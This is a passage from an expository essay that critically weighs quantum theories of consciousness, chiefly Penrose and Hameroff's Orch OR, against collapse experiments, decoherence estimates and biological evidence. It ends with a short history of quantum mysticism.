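With d = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres and R = 5 × 10⁻¹² metres, this is eight billion times smaller than before. The number of tubulins rises from 2 × 10¹⁰ to about 10²⁰, which is all the tubulin in the brain. Nuclei in a warm protein are probably more spread out than those in cold germanium, which would raise the number further. Hameroff and Penrose acknowledge that the spread is very uncertain, but their headline figure uses the most favourable assumption.

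Hameroff and Penrose also made two changes to the theory that affect the estimate. They now favour tubulin states that differ in the direction of electron spins instead of the position of electric charge. Moving a charge shifts the nearby nuclei a little, but they say spin's effect on the nuclei is "less clear". If flipping a spin hardly moves any mass, E is close to zero and the superposition almost never collapses.

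Hameroff and Penrose also changed the timing. Keeping billions of proteins in superposition for 25 milliseconds is very difficult, so they suggested that collapse might take only 10⁻⁸ seconds. The 40-cycle rhythm would then be a "beat", like the slow throb when two musicians play almost the same note. Vibrations of 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz differ by 40 cycles per second. The theory doesn't explain why the two frequencies should differ by just four parts in a million.

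A shorter collapse time also requires more mass. By the original arithmetic, a collapse in 10⁻⁸ seconds requires 5 × 10¹⁶ tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose say this would involve about a billion neurons, or 1 per cent of the brain, but that holds only if 5 per cent of the tubulins in each neuron take part. If the share were 0.1 per cent, as they assumed earlier, the superposition would need 50 billion neurons, more than half the brain. They describe all their numbers as extremely rough and the beat proposal as tentative.

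### Looking for radiation under a mountain

Penrose proposed how long a superposition lasts but gave no equation for its collapse. Diósi gave one by adding random noise to the Schrödinger equation, chosen so that superpositions collapse in a time of about ħ/E. The noise also constantly jostles every particle, and jostled charges emit radiation. If Diósi's equation is right, all ordinary matter should emit faint X-rays and gamma rays.

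His theory also smears each particle's mass over a minimum length, R₀, because if particles were exact points, E would be infinite and every superposition would collapse instantly. A smaller R₀ means faster collapse and more radiation, which increases as 1/R₀³. Diósi leaves R₀ for experiments to determine, while Penrose's rule sets it to the actual spread of the nuclei, so it can't be adjusted.

Catalina Curceanu and her colleagues, including Diósi, looked for the radiation with a germanium detector at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, under 1,400 metres of rock. They chose gamma-ray energies at which all 32 protons in a germanium nucleus should radiate together, making the signal 32² = 1,024 times that of a single proton. In about 62 days they recorded 576 events, and their simulation of ordinary radioactivity predicted 506. The number of extra events expected from collapse was

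1.8 × 10⁻²⁹ m³ / R₀³

With R₀ = 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the spread of nuclei in their detector, the expected number of events is more than 140,000. The team concluded that R₀ must be greater than 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about eleven times the predicted value.

The 70 events above the prediction are about three times the usual chance variation of 22, before allowing for errors in the simulation. If collapse had caused them, R₀ would be about 0.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, a value that later experiments exclude. In 2022 the Majorana Demonstrator, a germanium detector in the United States, raised the lower limit on R₀ to about 0.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres (corrected and converted to Diósi's convention).

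The strongest lower limit on R₀ so far comes from XENONnT, a dark matter detector at Gran Sasso that uses several tonnes of liquid xenon. In *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025) looked for X-rays with wavelengths about the size of an atom. At those wavelengths, radiation from electrons partly cancels radiation from protons, and theirs was the first search to allow for this. They found no sign of collapse, and the final 2026 version of their analysis gives R₀ > 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres with 95 per cent confidence. The same data ruled out a continuous version of the best-known objective-collapse theory with its originally proposed settings, provided the noise is equally strong at all frequencies.

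### What the experiments excluded

The Gran Sasso team excluded the combination of Diósi's equation and Penrose's length. Curceanu and colleagues complain that people later shortened this to "gravity-related collapse is ruled out". That doesn't follow, because Diósi's equation remains viable if R₀ is above the XENONnT limit. R₀ also can't be too large, because visible objects would then stay in superpositions long enough for us to notice. For an object 10 micrometres across, Aprile and colleagues put the upper limit at around 10⁻⁷ metres, about 200 times the lower limit.

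None of the three experiments tested Penrose's collapse time, because they looked for radiation, which his formula doesn't predict. A modified version of Diósi's equation, with weaker noise at high frequencies, could also produce less radiation than the detectors can measure.

In 2022 Maaneli Derakhshani, with Curceanu, Diósi and others, applied the Gran Sasso limit to Orch OR. Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022) reports that if the nuclei in each tubulin shift by only about their own width, collapse in 25 milliseconds would take around 10²³ tubulins, a thousand times more than the brain contains. The rough formula for blurred nuclei gives about the same answer, because raising R from 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres divides E by 10¹³, so the original 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins become 2 × 10²³. The XENONnT limit makes the number almost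 600 times larger again.

In the other case, each whole tubulin is in two places about 3 nanometres apart. Only about 10¹² tubulins would then have to take part, and the brain easily has that many. But together they would weigh about 0.2 micrograms, and they would all have to stay in one superposition for 25 milliseconds. The heaviest objects yet shown to interfere are sodium clumps that each weigh only as much as one and a half tubulins. Derakhshani and colleagues called Orch OR "highly implausible" when based on the simplest version of gravity-related collapse.

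Kelvin McQueen, Chalmers's co-author on conscious collapse, accepts the calculation. But he argues in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* (2023) that it refutes a theory Hameroff and Penrose never held, because they didn't adopt Diósi's equation. Collapse in Diósi's theory is gradual and keeps disturbing particles, whereas collapse in Penrose's theory is instantaneous and works backwards in time. When a particle collapses to one position in Penrose's theory, it becomes true that the particle was there all along, so nothing jolts it and it doesn't radiate.

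McQueen admits that this proposal has no exact mathematics, which Derakhshani and colleagues count as a weakness. McQueen thinks it may be reasonable to wait for better concepts, since the precise collapse theories have their own problems, including unwanted radiation and conflict with relativity. In *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective*, Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues (2025) also call Penrose's version of collapse plausible, but they see a large gap between events in microtubules and anything like perception or self-awareness.

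McQueen is right that the radiation searches didn't refute Penrose. But whether or not collapse produces radiation, the original tubulin estimate fails with the length that Penrose's own rule gives. To keep the figure of 25 milliseconds, Hameroff and Penrose would need shifts much larger than a nucleus, and they would have to explain how whole proteins could stay in two positions that far apart inside a living cell.

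### Károlyházy's uncertain spacetime

In the 1960s another Hungarian physicist, Frigyes Károlyházy, proposed that spacetime itself is slightly blurred. He argued that nobody can measure a length s more accurately than Δs, where

(Δs)³ = l²s

and l is the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. For a length of one metre, Δs is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴ metres. Károlyházy took this limit to mean that distances fluctuate at random, which gradually destroys the interference between an object's possible positions. This is a form of decoherence, so it doesn't solve the measurement problem, as *Gravitational Decoherence* (2017) points out. Penrose's proposal is meant to solve it.

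Károlyházy's fluctuations would also make charged particles radiate at a rate 10¹³ times higher than experiments allow. Figurato, Bassi and Donadi (2023), in *On the testability of the Károlyházy model*, avoided this conflict by dropping his assumption that the fluctuations travel as waves. Their version has one adjustable length, R_K, the distance over which the fluctuations stay similar. Increasing R_K reduces the radiation but also slows decoherence. They required a barely visible graphene disc, 10 micrometres across, to settle into one position within a hundredth of a second, about the shortest time the eye can notice, which meant R_K had to be less than 1.98 metres.

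Bortolotti, Piscicchia and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental exclusion of a generalized Károlyházy gravity-induced decoherence model*, reanalysed the 62 days of data from Gran Sasso and found that R_K must exceed 4.64 metres. No value of R_K satisfies both this limit and the disc condition. A defender could drop the disc condition, but then the model would no longer explain why we never see small objects in two places.

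SciTechDaily's *What Kills Schrödinger's Cat?* (2026) reported the result as the end of a 60-year-old theory, but noted that gravity may still play some part in decoherence. The result has no direct bearing on Orch OR, which doesn't use Károlyházy's model. It does matter for attempts to save Diósi's equation by making the noise stronger at some frequencies than others, because the noise in the revised Károlyházy model already varies this way and the model still predicts too much radiation.

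### Can anyone refute a theory with no equation for collapse?

Experimenters can test Penrose's collapse time, ħ/E, without an equation for the collapse itself. They would put an object into a superposition with a known E, isolate it, and check whether interference is still possible long after ħ/E. If it is, the formula is wrong. In 2003 Penrose and three colleagues proposed doing this with a tiny mirror. Hameroff and Penrose suggest a crystal 10 micrometres wide, held for seconds or minutes in a superposition of two positions about the width of a nucleus apart. Nobody has yet done either experiment, because heat and stray gas destroy the interference before ħ/E has passed.

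Such a test would be fair only if Penrose's supporters stated in advance the spread they assume for the nuclei. Otherwise, if the superposition lasted longer than predicted, they could blame the assumed spread instead of the formula. For shifts this small, treating the nuclei as sharply located or as spread over 5 × 10⁻¹² metres changes the predicted collapse time by a factor of roughly a billion.

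Jusufi, Singleton and Lobo (2026), in *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy*, propose the missing equation, in which an object's wave function acts as a source of gravity and so affects itself. The equation has no random noise, and they say that the Gran Sasso limit doesn't apply to it. But it is deterministic, so a complete theory would still have to explain why measurements on identically prepared particles give different results, and why those results follow the Born rule. Even that theory would describe only collapse and include nothing about experience.

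University of Arizona's *Orch OR* gives two results that Hameroff says would count against the biological half of the theory: failing to find quantum effects in microtubules, or finding effects that anaesthetics don't weaken. Finding effects that anaesthetics do weaken would only weakly support the theory, since microtubules could have such effects even if gravity never caused a collapse. According to Mapping Ignorance's *On the quantum theory of consciousness*, Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues wanted something more basic, a precise description of the quantum states in microtubules, how those states become entangled, and how they last long enough. Without that description, Hameroff and Penrose can respond to a bad result by replacing one kind of tubulin state with another. They have already moved from charges to spins, though for other reasons.

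The non-computable rule is the hardest part of the theory to test. If experimenters recorded a million collapses in living neurons and found that the results didn't follow the Born rule, that would be a major discovery. It wouldn't show that the process was non-computable, though, because a program can reproduce any finite list of results by storing it. Penrose would have to write down the rule, prove that no program can follow it, and derive a prediction that differs from those of computable rules.

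## Whether quantum effects matter in the working brain

Penrose and Hameroff's theory requires superpositions in microtubules to last until gravity ends them. Someone who rejects their view of gravity could still think quantum effects help produce thought. This is trivially true because chemistry depends on quantum mechanics, but a neuroscientist can look up the shapes of proteins and the strengths of chemical bonds and model a neuron without using a wave function. The model would go wrong only if a superposition or an entangled state lasted long enough, and extended far enough, to change when neurons fire.

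### A neuron that fires and doesn't fire

In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how long quantum superpositions in the brain could last. When a neuron fires, sodium ions rush in through its membrane and change the voltage across it by about 0.1 volts. In a typical nerve fibre 10 centimetres long, this takes about a million ions. If the neuron is in a superposition of firing and not firing, each of those ions is in a superposition of being inside and outside the membrane, two positions about 10 nanometres apart.

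Any particle that bounces off an ion carries away a record of where the ion was. At body temperature, water molecules and ions have a quantum wavelength of about 0.03 nanometres, fine enough to distinguish two places 10 nanometres apart, so one collision is enough. An ion in water goes only about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds between collisions, and a record of any one of the million ions decoheres the whole neuron:

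τ ≈ 10⁻¹⁴ s / 10⁶ = 10⁻²⁰ s

The electric pull of the nearest ions would also destroy a neuron's superposition of firing and not firing, in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, so Tegmark's rough estimate would have to be wrong by about sixteen powers of ten for the superposition to last that long.

For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink in the electrical polarisation that carries a charge of about a thousand electrons and travels along the tube. If the kink is in a superposition of two places at least a tube's width apart, the nearest ion destroys the superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The kink would take several million times longer to travel along even a short microtubule.

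Tegmark also has an argument that doesn't depend on these numbers. Even if some well-protected part of the brain stayed in superposition for a long time, it would have to affect neurons to influence speech or movement, and the neurons would then decohere it. A protected quantum process could still pass a result to the neurons, as a quantum computer passes one to a screen, but no pattern of firing could stay in superposition with it.

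### The reply from Hameroff's side

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, accept the result for neurons but say that Tegmark analysed the wrong model of microtubules. In Orch OR, each tubulin protein is in a superposition of two shapes, and there is no travelling kink. They replace Tegmark's charge with tubulin's electric dipole (equal positive and negative charges a small distance apart), allow for the way water weakens electric forces, and obtain a time that varies as

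τ ∝ a⁴ / (p × s)

Here a is the distance to the nearest ion, p is the dipole's strength, and s is the distance between the two superposed positions. The new estimate is 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, eight or nine orders of magnitude longer than Tegmark's.

About seven of those powers of ten come from s. Tegmark used 24 nanometres, the width of the tube, while Hagan and colleagues use a few millionths of a nanometre, the width of an atomic nucleus. If the atoms in the protein moved by 0.1 nanometres instead, about the width of one atom, the same formula would give roughly 10⁻⁹ seconds. Using such a small distance creates a serious difficulty for Orch OR. Two shapes that differ by only the width of a nucleus affect the surrounding ions in almost the same way, so it is hard to see how the difference between them could determine whether the cell fires.

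Hagan and colleagues get decoherence times of 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds by supposing that ordered water and a gel of the protein actin shield whole bundles of microtubules. Their formula includes the fourth power of the distance to the ions, so keeping ions ten times farther away makes the time up to ten thousand times longer. The shield would have to keep disruptive ions more than 100 nanometres away, although ions in a cell are typically about 2 nanometres apart.

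They also suggest that metabolic energy could protect the superposition, as pumping energy into a laser keeps its light waves in step. But laser light is close to the most classical state light can have, and pumping a laser doesn't preserve a superposition of two different beams.

One of their criticisms is fair, but it also applies to their own formula. In Tegmark's formula for nearby ions, superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, but experimenters find the opposite. Another recalculation, *Quantum Models of Mind*, gives 10⁻⁹ seconds for a microtubule disturbed by ions and 10⁻¹⁶ seconds for one disturbed by dipoles. Estimates for microtubules thus range from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹ seconds, mainly because the calculations differ in what is in superposition.

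In 2009 Laura McKemmish, Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues questioned whether tubulin has two suitable states. Hameroff and Penrose had proposed that electrons in ring-shaped parts of the protein switch between two arrangements and that the protein's shape follows. The electrons in such rings spread over the whole ring in a single stable state, so they have no second arrangement to switch to, even though chemists often draw the rings in two ways. Tubulin does change shape when it breaks down the fuel molecule GTP, but that change helps microtubules fall apart, and using it for rapid switching would consume far too much energy.

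Reimers's group also studied a mechanism that the physicist Herbert Fröhlich proposed in 1968, in which a steady supply of energy makes many molecular vibrations settle into one shared motion. They found that a version with large-scale quantum coherence would need far more energy than a cell could survive. Defenders of Orch OR object that the calculation used simple chains instead of tubes. That difference may affect the numbers, but the defenders still need to show by calculation that a tube would need less energy.

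### Birds and photosynthesis

Warmth alone doesn't rule out useful quantum effects. European robins can sense the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. The leading explanation is that light makes an electron jump inside cryptochrome, a protein in the bird's eye, leaving two unpaired electrons in the entangled singlet state. The Earth's field and the magnetism of nearby nuclei turn the electrons' spins, so the pair moves back and forth between singlet and triplet states. The two states lead to different chemical products, and the bird could use the balance between them to sense which way it is facing.

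In a field of 50 millionths of a tesla, an electron's spin turns about 1.4 million times a second. The pair must therefore stay coherent for around a microsecond, ten million times longer than Tegmark estimated for a kink in a microtubule. This is plausible because collisions disturb an electron's spin much less than an ion's position. Researchers have found that very weak radio waves can disorient robins and that, in a test tube, robin cryptochrome responds to magnetic fields. They have not yet shown that cryptochrome works this way in a living bird.

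Photosynthesis was once the more famous example. In 2007 a group at Berkeley fired laser pulses at a light-gathering bacterial protein cooled to −196 °C and saw oscillations that lasted more than half a picosecond. They took these as evidence that energy travels through the protein in a superposition of several routes. In a 2020 review, Jianshu Cao and colleagues concluded that the long-lasting oscillations came from vibrating molecules, and that the superpositions of electronic states disappear too quickly to help the plant or bacterium. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) cites that review but still lists photosynthesis as a case where quantum coherence is useful.

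### Light in microtubules

Experiments on microtubules need the same caution. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and glows. In *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (2023), Kalra, Benny and colleagues attached a dye that drains energy from tryptophan and measured how quickly the glow faded at different dye concentrations. From this they calculated that energy travels about 6.6 nanometres along a microtubule, nearly the width of one tubulin. The standard theory, in which energy hops at random between molecules, predicted only 1.5 nanometres. The anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduced the distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres.

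Ma and Wang think quantum coherence is the more natural explanation for the long distance. Kalra and colleagues, who include Hameroff and Penrose, suggest a more ordinary explanation, that some of the molecules are so close together that their electron clouds may overlap. This would speed up the hopping, and the standard formula ignores the overlap. They think the anaesthetics weaken the electrical coupling between molecules, and they consider it unlikely that cells use the effect.

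The doses also count against a connection with unconsciousness. Kalra and colleagues used both drugs at 50 micromolar. Etomidate anaesthetises tadpoles at about 2 micromolar, while isoflurane anaesthetises mammals at around 300. If reduced energy travel caused unconsciousness, etomidate should have reduced it much more than isoflurane did, but the reductions were nearly equal.

In *Ultraviolet superradiance from mega-networks of tryptophan in biological architectures* (2023), Nathan Babcock and colleagues looked for superradiance, a collective effect that makes a group of molecules emit light faster. If N molecules share one packet of energy equally, each has an amplitude of 1/√N. When all the amplitudes add in step, the total is N × 1/√N = √N. The emission rate is proportional to the square of this total, so the group emits light N times faster than one molecule would. The team calculated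 that networks of more than 100,000 tryptophans in microtubules should have strongly superradiant states. They tested this by measuring the share of absorbed light that the protein re-emitted, which rose from about 11 per cent in separate tubulins to about 18 per cent in microtubules.

That agrees with their calculation, but tryptophan's brightness also depends heavily on its surroundings, so packing tubulins together could change it without any collective effect. Superradiance with a single packet of energy also has a classical counterpart. N radio aerials working in step have N times the energy of one but radiate N² times the power, so they lose their energy N times faster. A superradiant state also decays faster, which makes it a poor place to store information for a thought.

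Both experiments used ultraviolet lamps or lasers, but the inside of the skull is dark. Exciting a tryptophan takes about 4.4 electronvolts, while the typical thermal energy in the brain is 0.027 electronvolts. The chance that heat supplies that much energy is about 10⁻⁷². Some chemical reactions in cells do produce faint light, but a defender of a quantum theory would have to show that there is enough of it, at the right wavelength, to affect neurons. The excitations also last for nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times less than a neuron takes to fire.

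### Do anaesthetics work on microtubules?

Even if microtubules have no useful quantum states, they could still play a part in anaesthesia. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024), Khan, Huang and colleagues gave eight male rats a drug that binds to microtubules and stabilises them. They repeatedly anaesthetised the rats with isoflurane before and after the drug, and timed how long each rat took to stop turning over when placed on its back. The people timing the rats didn't know which injection each had received. After the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds).

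Every rat had its drug-free sessions first, so the delay could come from growing used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that this could explain about 40 seconds, by multiplying a daily increase of 2.5 seconds by 16 days. But without eight outlying sessions, the confidence interval for the whole delay is only 13 to 43 seconds. They also studied four rats that didn't receive the drug. In one series of sessions, held every two or three days, these rats slowed by 4.5 seconds a day. The same multiplication then gives

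4.5 × 16 = 72 seconds

which is the whole effect. The comparison isn't exact, because those rats were older and had been through many earlier sessions, but it shows that the experiment needed a group that received dummy injections on the same schedule.

According to Ma and Wang, a 2025 study in mice broadly replicated the finding with different microtubule drugs. An earlier study of breast cancer patients found that those who had taken such drugs needed more painkillers during surgery, but not more anaesthetic.

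If the effect is real, there are ordinary ways to explain it. Microtubules are the tracks that carry proteins to synapses, where neurons pass signals to each other. Anaesthetics can also change tau, a protein that stabilises microtubules, as *Transient changes in white matter microstructure during general anesthesia* describes. Isoflurane has other well-established targets too, especially GABA-A receptors, which quieten neurons. Mice whose GABA-A receptors don't work properly are somewhat resistant to it.

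### Xenon with and without nuclear spin

A stranger result involves xenon, an anaesthetic gas that hardly takes part in chemical reactions. Its isotopes have the same electrons but different numbers of neutrons, and only some of their nuclei have spin, which makes them act as tiny magnets. In 2018 Na Li and colleagues tested four isotopes on 80 mice, 20 for each. *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* gives the doses at which half the mice could no longer right themselves:

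| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Dose (per cent of an atmosphere) |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 105 ± 7 |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 99 ± 5 |
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 70 ± 4 |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 72 ± 5 |

Mass can't easily explain the differences in dose. Xenon-131 and xenon-132 differ in mass by less than 1 per cent but by 29 points in dose, while xenon-132 and xenon-134 differ more in mass and hardly at all in dose. An impurity in the gas could explain them, since each isotope needs its own purified supply, and testing 20 mice with the same supply doesn't average out an impurity.

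If nuclear spin is the cause, the mechanism could resemble the robin's compass. Xenon might alter a reaction involving a pair of unpaired electrons, and a magnetic nucleus would change how quickly the pair switches between singlet and triplet states. That would be a real quantum effect on anaesthesia, but it would be local and brief, and the mouse could lose consciousness because of the chemicals the reaction produces. *Magnetic field effects in biology* also describes a well-known target for xenon, the NMDA receptor, which normally helps excite neurons.

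### Fisher's phosphorus nuclei

The physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed a way for nuclear spins to store quantum information in the brain. A nucleus with spin ½ is unaffected by electric fields except through much weaker magnetic effects, so the jostling charges that ruin Tegmark's superpositions hardly disturb it. Phosphorus has such a nucleus and is common in cells. *A New Spin on Neural Processing* sets out the mechanism, which runs roughly as follows:

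1. An enzyme splits pyrophosphate, which has two phosphorus atoms, into two phosphates whose nuclear spins are entangled.
2. The phosphates join calcium to form Posner molecules, clusters of nine calcium atoms and six phosphates, which shelter the spins.
3. Entangled Posner molecules enter different neurons.
4. In each neuron, Posner molecules may bind in pairs and break apart, with odds that depend on their spins.
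5. Breaking apart releases calcium, which makes the neuron release its chemical signals, so the firing of the two neurons becomes correlated.

Tegmark's argument allows this kind of hidden process, since the neurons receive only its results. Fisher originally estimated that the entanglement could last for hours or even days. In 2018 Thomas Player and Peter Hore calculated an upper limit of 37 minutes and expected the true figure to be much lower. In 2023 Shivang Agarwal and colleagues found that Posner molecules lack the symmetry Fisher had assumed, and that entanglement between them would disappear in less than a second. But they calculated that a smaller cluster, with four phosphates, could keep its entanglement for hundreds of seconds.

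Nobody has observed entangled Posner molecules in a test tube or an animal. Ma and Wang describe a 2020 experiment in which researchers injected two calcium isotopes into the brains of anaesthetised mice. Calcium-43 is magnetic and should disturb the phosphorus spins, but it had the same effect on the depth of anaesthesia as ordinary calcium-40. This result counts against the proposal, though not decisively, because the experiment didn't establish how much of the injected calcium ended up in Posner molecules.

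Lithium isotopes have different effects on hyperactive rats, as Fisher's group had predicted. But lithium-7 is about 17 per cent heavier than lithium-6, which is enough to change ordinary chemistry, and a later study attributed a related effect on calcium phosphate to this difference in mass.

Two neurons can fire together because they receive the same signal, so correlated firing alone wouldn't be enough to show a quantum effect. Experimenters would need to find correlations that no shared signal could produce. *Psychedelics and the quantum brain* suggests looking for them by giving an animal pairs of drug molecules with entangled nuclear spins, but says this is far beyond what is currently feasible.

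### A signal in time with the heartbeat

One group says it has seen signs of entanglement in people. Christian Kerskens (2018), in *Cardiac-evoked long-range quantum entanglement in the conscious brain*, scanned 40 volunteers at Trinity College Dublin with a magnetic resonance sequence designed to suppress the usual signal from water. Another signal appeared across the brain for about 270 milliseconds with every heartbeat. In 2022 Kerskens and David López-Pérez published a longer version of the argument. It borrows the idea, from research on quantum gravity, that if two quantum systems become entangled only through a third, the third can't be classical. Kerskens and López-Pérez take the signal as evidence that some unknown brain process entangles the spins of hydrogen nuclei in water. They also report that the signal weakens when people fall asleep, and later work linked it to short-term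 memory.

The chemist Warren S. Warren replied that signals of this type are well known in ordinary liquids. Every magnetised nucleus adds slightly to the magnetic field acting on the others, and these long-range fields can produce the signal without entanglement. Blood flow and the slight swelling of the brain with each heartbeat would make the signal rise and fall, and sleep changes both.

The signal's name, "zero-quantum coherence", also makes it sound more exotic than it is. In a 3-tesla scanner at body temperature, only about ten more hydrogen nuclei per million point along the field than against it. A pair of spins in a mixture of complete randomness and perfect entanglement counts as entangled only if the entangled share exceeds one third. The scanner's own field and pulses can produce a share of only about one in 100,000, so a coherence signal by itself isn't evidence of entanglement.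 Kerskens and López-Pérez maintain that their controls exclude the ordinary explanations. As of April 2026, Ma and Wang knew of no independent replication.

### Entangling a brain with a quantum computer

Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, propose more direct experiments. Hartmut Neven leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, and his co-authors include the neuroscientist Christof Koch. They drop Penrose's appeal to gravity and propose that experience occurs when a superposition forms, rather than when it collapses, as Penrose held. If collapse caused experience, they argue, measuring one of several entangled particles could instantly create an experience far away, and people could use this to send messages faster than light.

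Some researchers plan to begin by repeating the xenon experiment with fruit flies and with brain organoids, small clusters of human brain cells grown in a dish. They think a magnetic xenon nucleus may weaken the anaesthetic by allowing larger superpositions and so a richer experience. But if magnetic xenon had been the stronger anaesthetic, they could just as easily have argued that its nuclei disturb the brain's superpositions. The isotope result would be better evidence if the theory had predicted which kind of xenon would be weaker.

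A proposed experiment would place a piece of biological material, such as a microtubule or a nerve cell, between two quantum bits that have no direct link. If the material can entangle them, it needs a quantum description. This would be a good test for unknown quantum behaviour in cells, but not for consciousness, because a suitable crystal could pass it too.

The most ambitious proposal is to entangle a person's brain with a quantum computer and test whether the person's experience becomes richer. Any new input to the brain might enrich experience, as a cochlear implant does for a deaf person, so the experiment would need a control in which the computer sends the same signals but its quantum bits have already decohered. If volunteers who didn't know which version they were getting could reliably tell the difference, that would be remarkable evidence that entanglement affects experience.

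### Wiest's case for a quantum theory

The neuroscientist Michael Wiest, who led the rat study, argues in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025) that the evidence already favours Orch OR. Chemists noticed more than a century ago that the better an anaesthetic gas dissolves in olive oil, the less of it a patient needs. Half doses of two different gases also add up to about one full dose, even if the gases have very different effects on a given ion channel. Wiest infers that the gases may share one main target. He suggests that this target is the microtubule, because computer models of how the gases bind to tubulin predict their relative strengths.

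The olive oil pattern is weak evidence for any particular target. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb found that anaesthetics block luciferase, the protein that makes fireflies glow, in almost exactly the order of their strength in animals. Luciferase has nothing to do with human consciousness. Many proteins have greasy pockets that anaesthetics fit into, so we would expect a pocket in tubulin to show the same pattern whether or not it had a role in anaesthesia.

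Wiest also points out that anaesthetics immobilise single-celled organisms, which have microtubules but no neurons. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* reports an opposing argument from Bernard Baars and David Edelman. They argue that microtubules are found in plants and in brain regions that don't seem to contribute to consciousness, so having them can't be what makes a system conscious.

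He finds further support in psychology. People's answers can depend on the order of the questions, and the mathematics of quantum probability describes some of these effects well. But that doesn't show that the brain relies on quantum effects, because the same mathematics can describe physically different systems, as the sine function does for a pendulum and an alternating current.

Wiest's main philosophical reason for wanting a quantum theory is the unity of experience. We see a red, round apple as one thing, although different groups of neurons respond to its colour and its shape. He argues that a classical brain, like a tornado, is only a collection of parts acting on their neighbours, and that an entangled state is a real whole that could match a unified experience. But entanglement is too common to pick out a mind, because decoherence thoroughly entangles a warm brain with the blood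 and air around it. Wiest recognises the problem of explaining why minds are separate, and he needs a rule for what belongs to one person's experience.

To get from glowing protein to consciousness, a defender of his view would have to establish several things:

- The effect occurs in living neurons, without a laboratory light source.
- It involves a superposition or entanglement that classical physics can't imitate.
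- It lasts long enough, and spreads across enough cells, to change when neurons fire.
- Anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by stopping it, and not through their other effects.
- Experience depends on the quantum state itself, and not just on the firing that results.

Wiest cites Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group, which reports that stimulating microtubules at certain frequencies changes the voltage of living neurons, even across several cells. Independent confirmation would give some support to the third item but would not establish the second, because guitar strings and radio aerials also resonate at particular frequencies. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes repeating Babcock's measurements with clinical doses of anaesthetics to see whether the collective glow weakens in proportion to the dose and recovers afterwards. The test would be more informative if it included similar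 molecules that bind to tubulin but don't cause anaesthesia.

The robin experiments suggest how to test the last two items. Researchers disrupted the birds' compass with radio waves too weak to heat tissue or, as far as anyone knows, to affect ordinary chemistry. A quantum theory of consciousness could predict a frequency that should destroy the proposed state without affecting anything else in the neuron. If animals lost consciousness at that frequency but stayed awake at neighbouring ones, the ordinary explanations would be very hard to defend.

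## Why these claims attract mysticism

People who believe that quantum physics and the mind are connected usually encounter the idea in a book about healing or a film about creating your own reality. Quantum mysticism is the use of quantum physics to support spiritual or magical beliefs that the physics doesn't imply, such as the belief that patients can cure themselves by "observing" a healthy body.

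Idealism and the panpsychism that Philip Goff defends are often called mysticism too, but they are philosophical positions with their own arguments. Idealists hold that reality is mental and matter depends on mind. George Berkeley argued for idealism in 1710 on the grounds that we perceive only our own ideas and can't make sense of unperceived matter. Most philosophers reject this argument, but they can identify the step they reject, and no step relies on an experiment. Idealists engage in quantum mysticism when they claim that physicists have confirmed idealism in the laboratory.

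### What the founders believed

People have mixed mysticism with quantum mechanics since the theory began. In 1928 the astronomer Arthur Eddington wrote that the stuff of the world is mind-stuff. He reasoned that physics gives us only pointer readings and the relations between them, and that we know what lies behind the readings only in the case of our own minds. The philosopher Philip Goff now uses a similar argument. The argument would work just as well if Newton's physics were true. Eddington also denied that the new physics proved religion.

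Erwin Schrödinger admired Vedanta, a Hindu philosophy in which all selves are ultimately one. He set out this view in an essay in the autumn of 1925, a few months before he published his equation, so the equation can't have led him to it. His biographer Walter Moore found his interests in Vedanta and physics "strangely dissociated". Wolfgang Pauli came closer to joining physics and mysticism. He corresponded for decades with the psychologist Carl Jung, and they hoped to find a single order beneath mind and matter that would explain meaningful coincidences.

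In a 2009 article on this "forgotten controversy", Juan Miguel Marin describes how the founders of quantum mechanics used the word "mystical" both for and against giving consciousness a place in the theory. Max Planck told a newspaper in 1931 that he regarded consciousness as fundamental and matter as derived from it. In a conversation published in 1932, the writer James Murphy told Albert Einstein that the British press credited him with much the same view. "No physicist believes that," Einstein replied. "Otherwise he wouldn't be a physicist." According to Marin, Niels Bohr had rejected the need for a conscious observer by 1927, but suspected that understanding consciousness might require more than the laws of physics.

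### Underemployed physicists in Berkeley

In *How the Hippies Saved Physics* (2011), the historian David Kaiser describes how American physics departments grew quickly after the Second World War and spent little time on what the equations meant. Budget cuts around 1970 then left many young physicists without secure jobs. In 1975 Elizabeth Rauscher and George Weissmann started an informal seminar in Berkeley, the Fundamental Fysiks Group, whose members discussed telepathy, Eastern religion and Bell's theorem.

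John Bell had proved in 1964 that entangled particles can be more strongly correlated than would be possible if each particle carried its own results and no influence travelled faster than light. Few American physicists paid attention at the time, but several members of the group did, partly because they hoped entanglement would explain telepathy.

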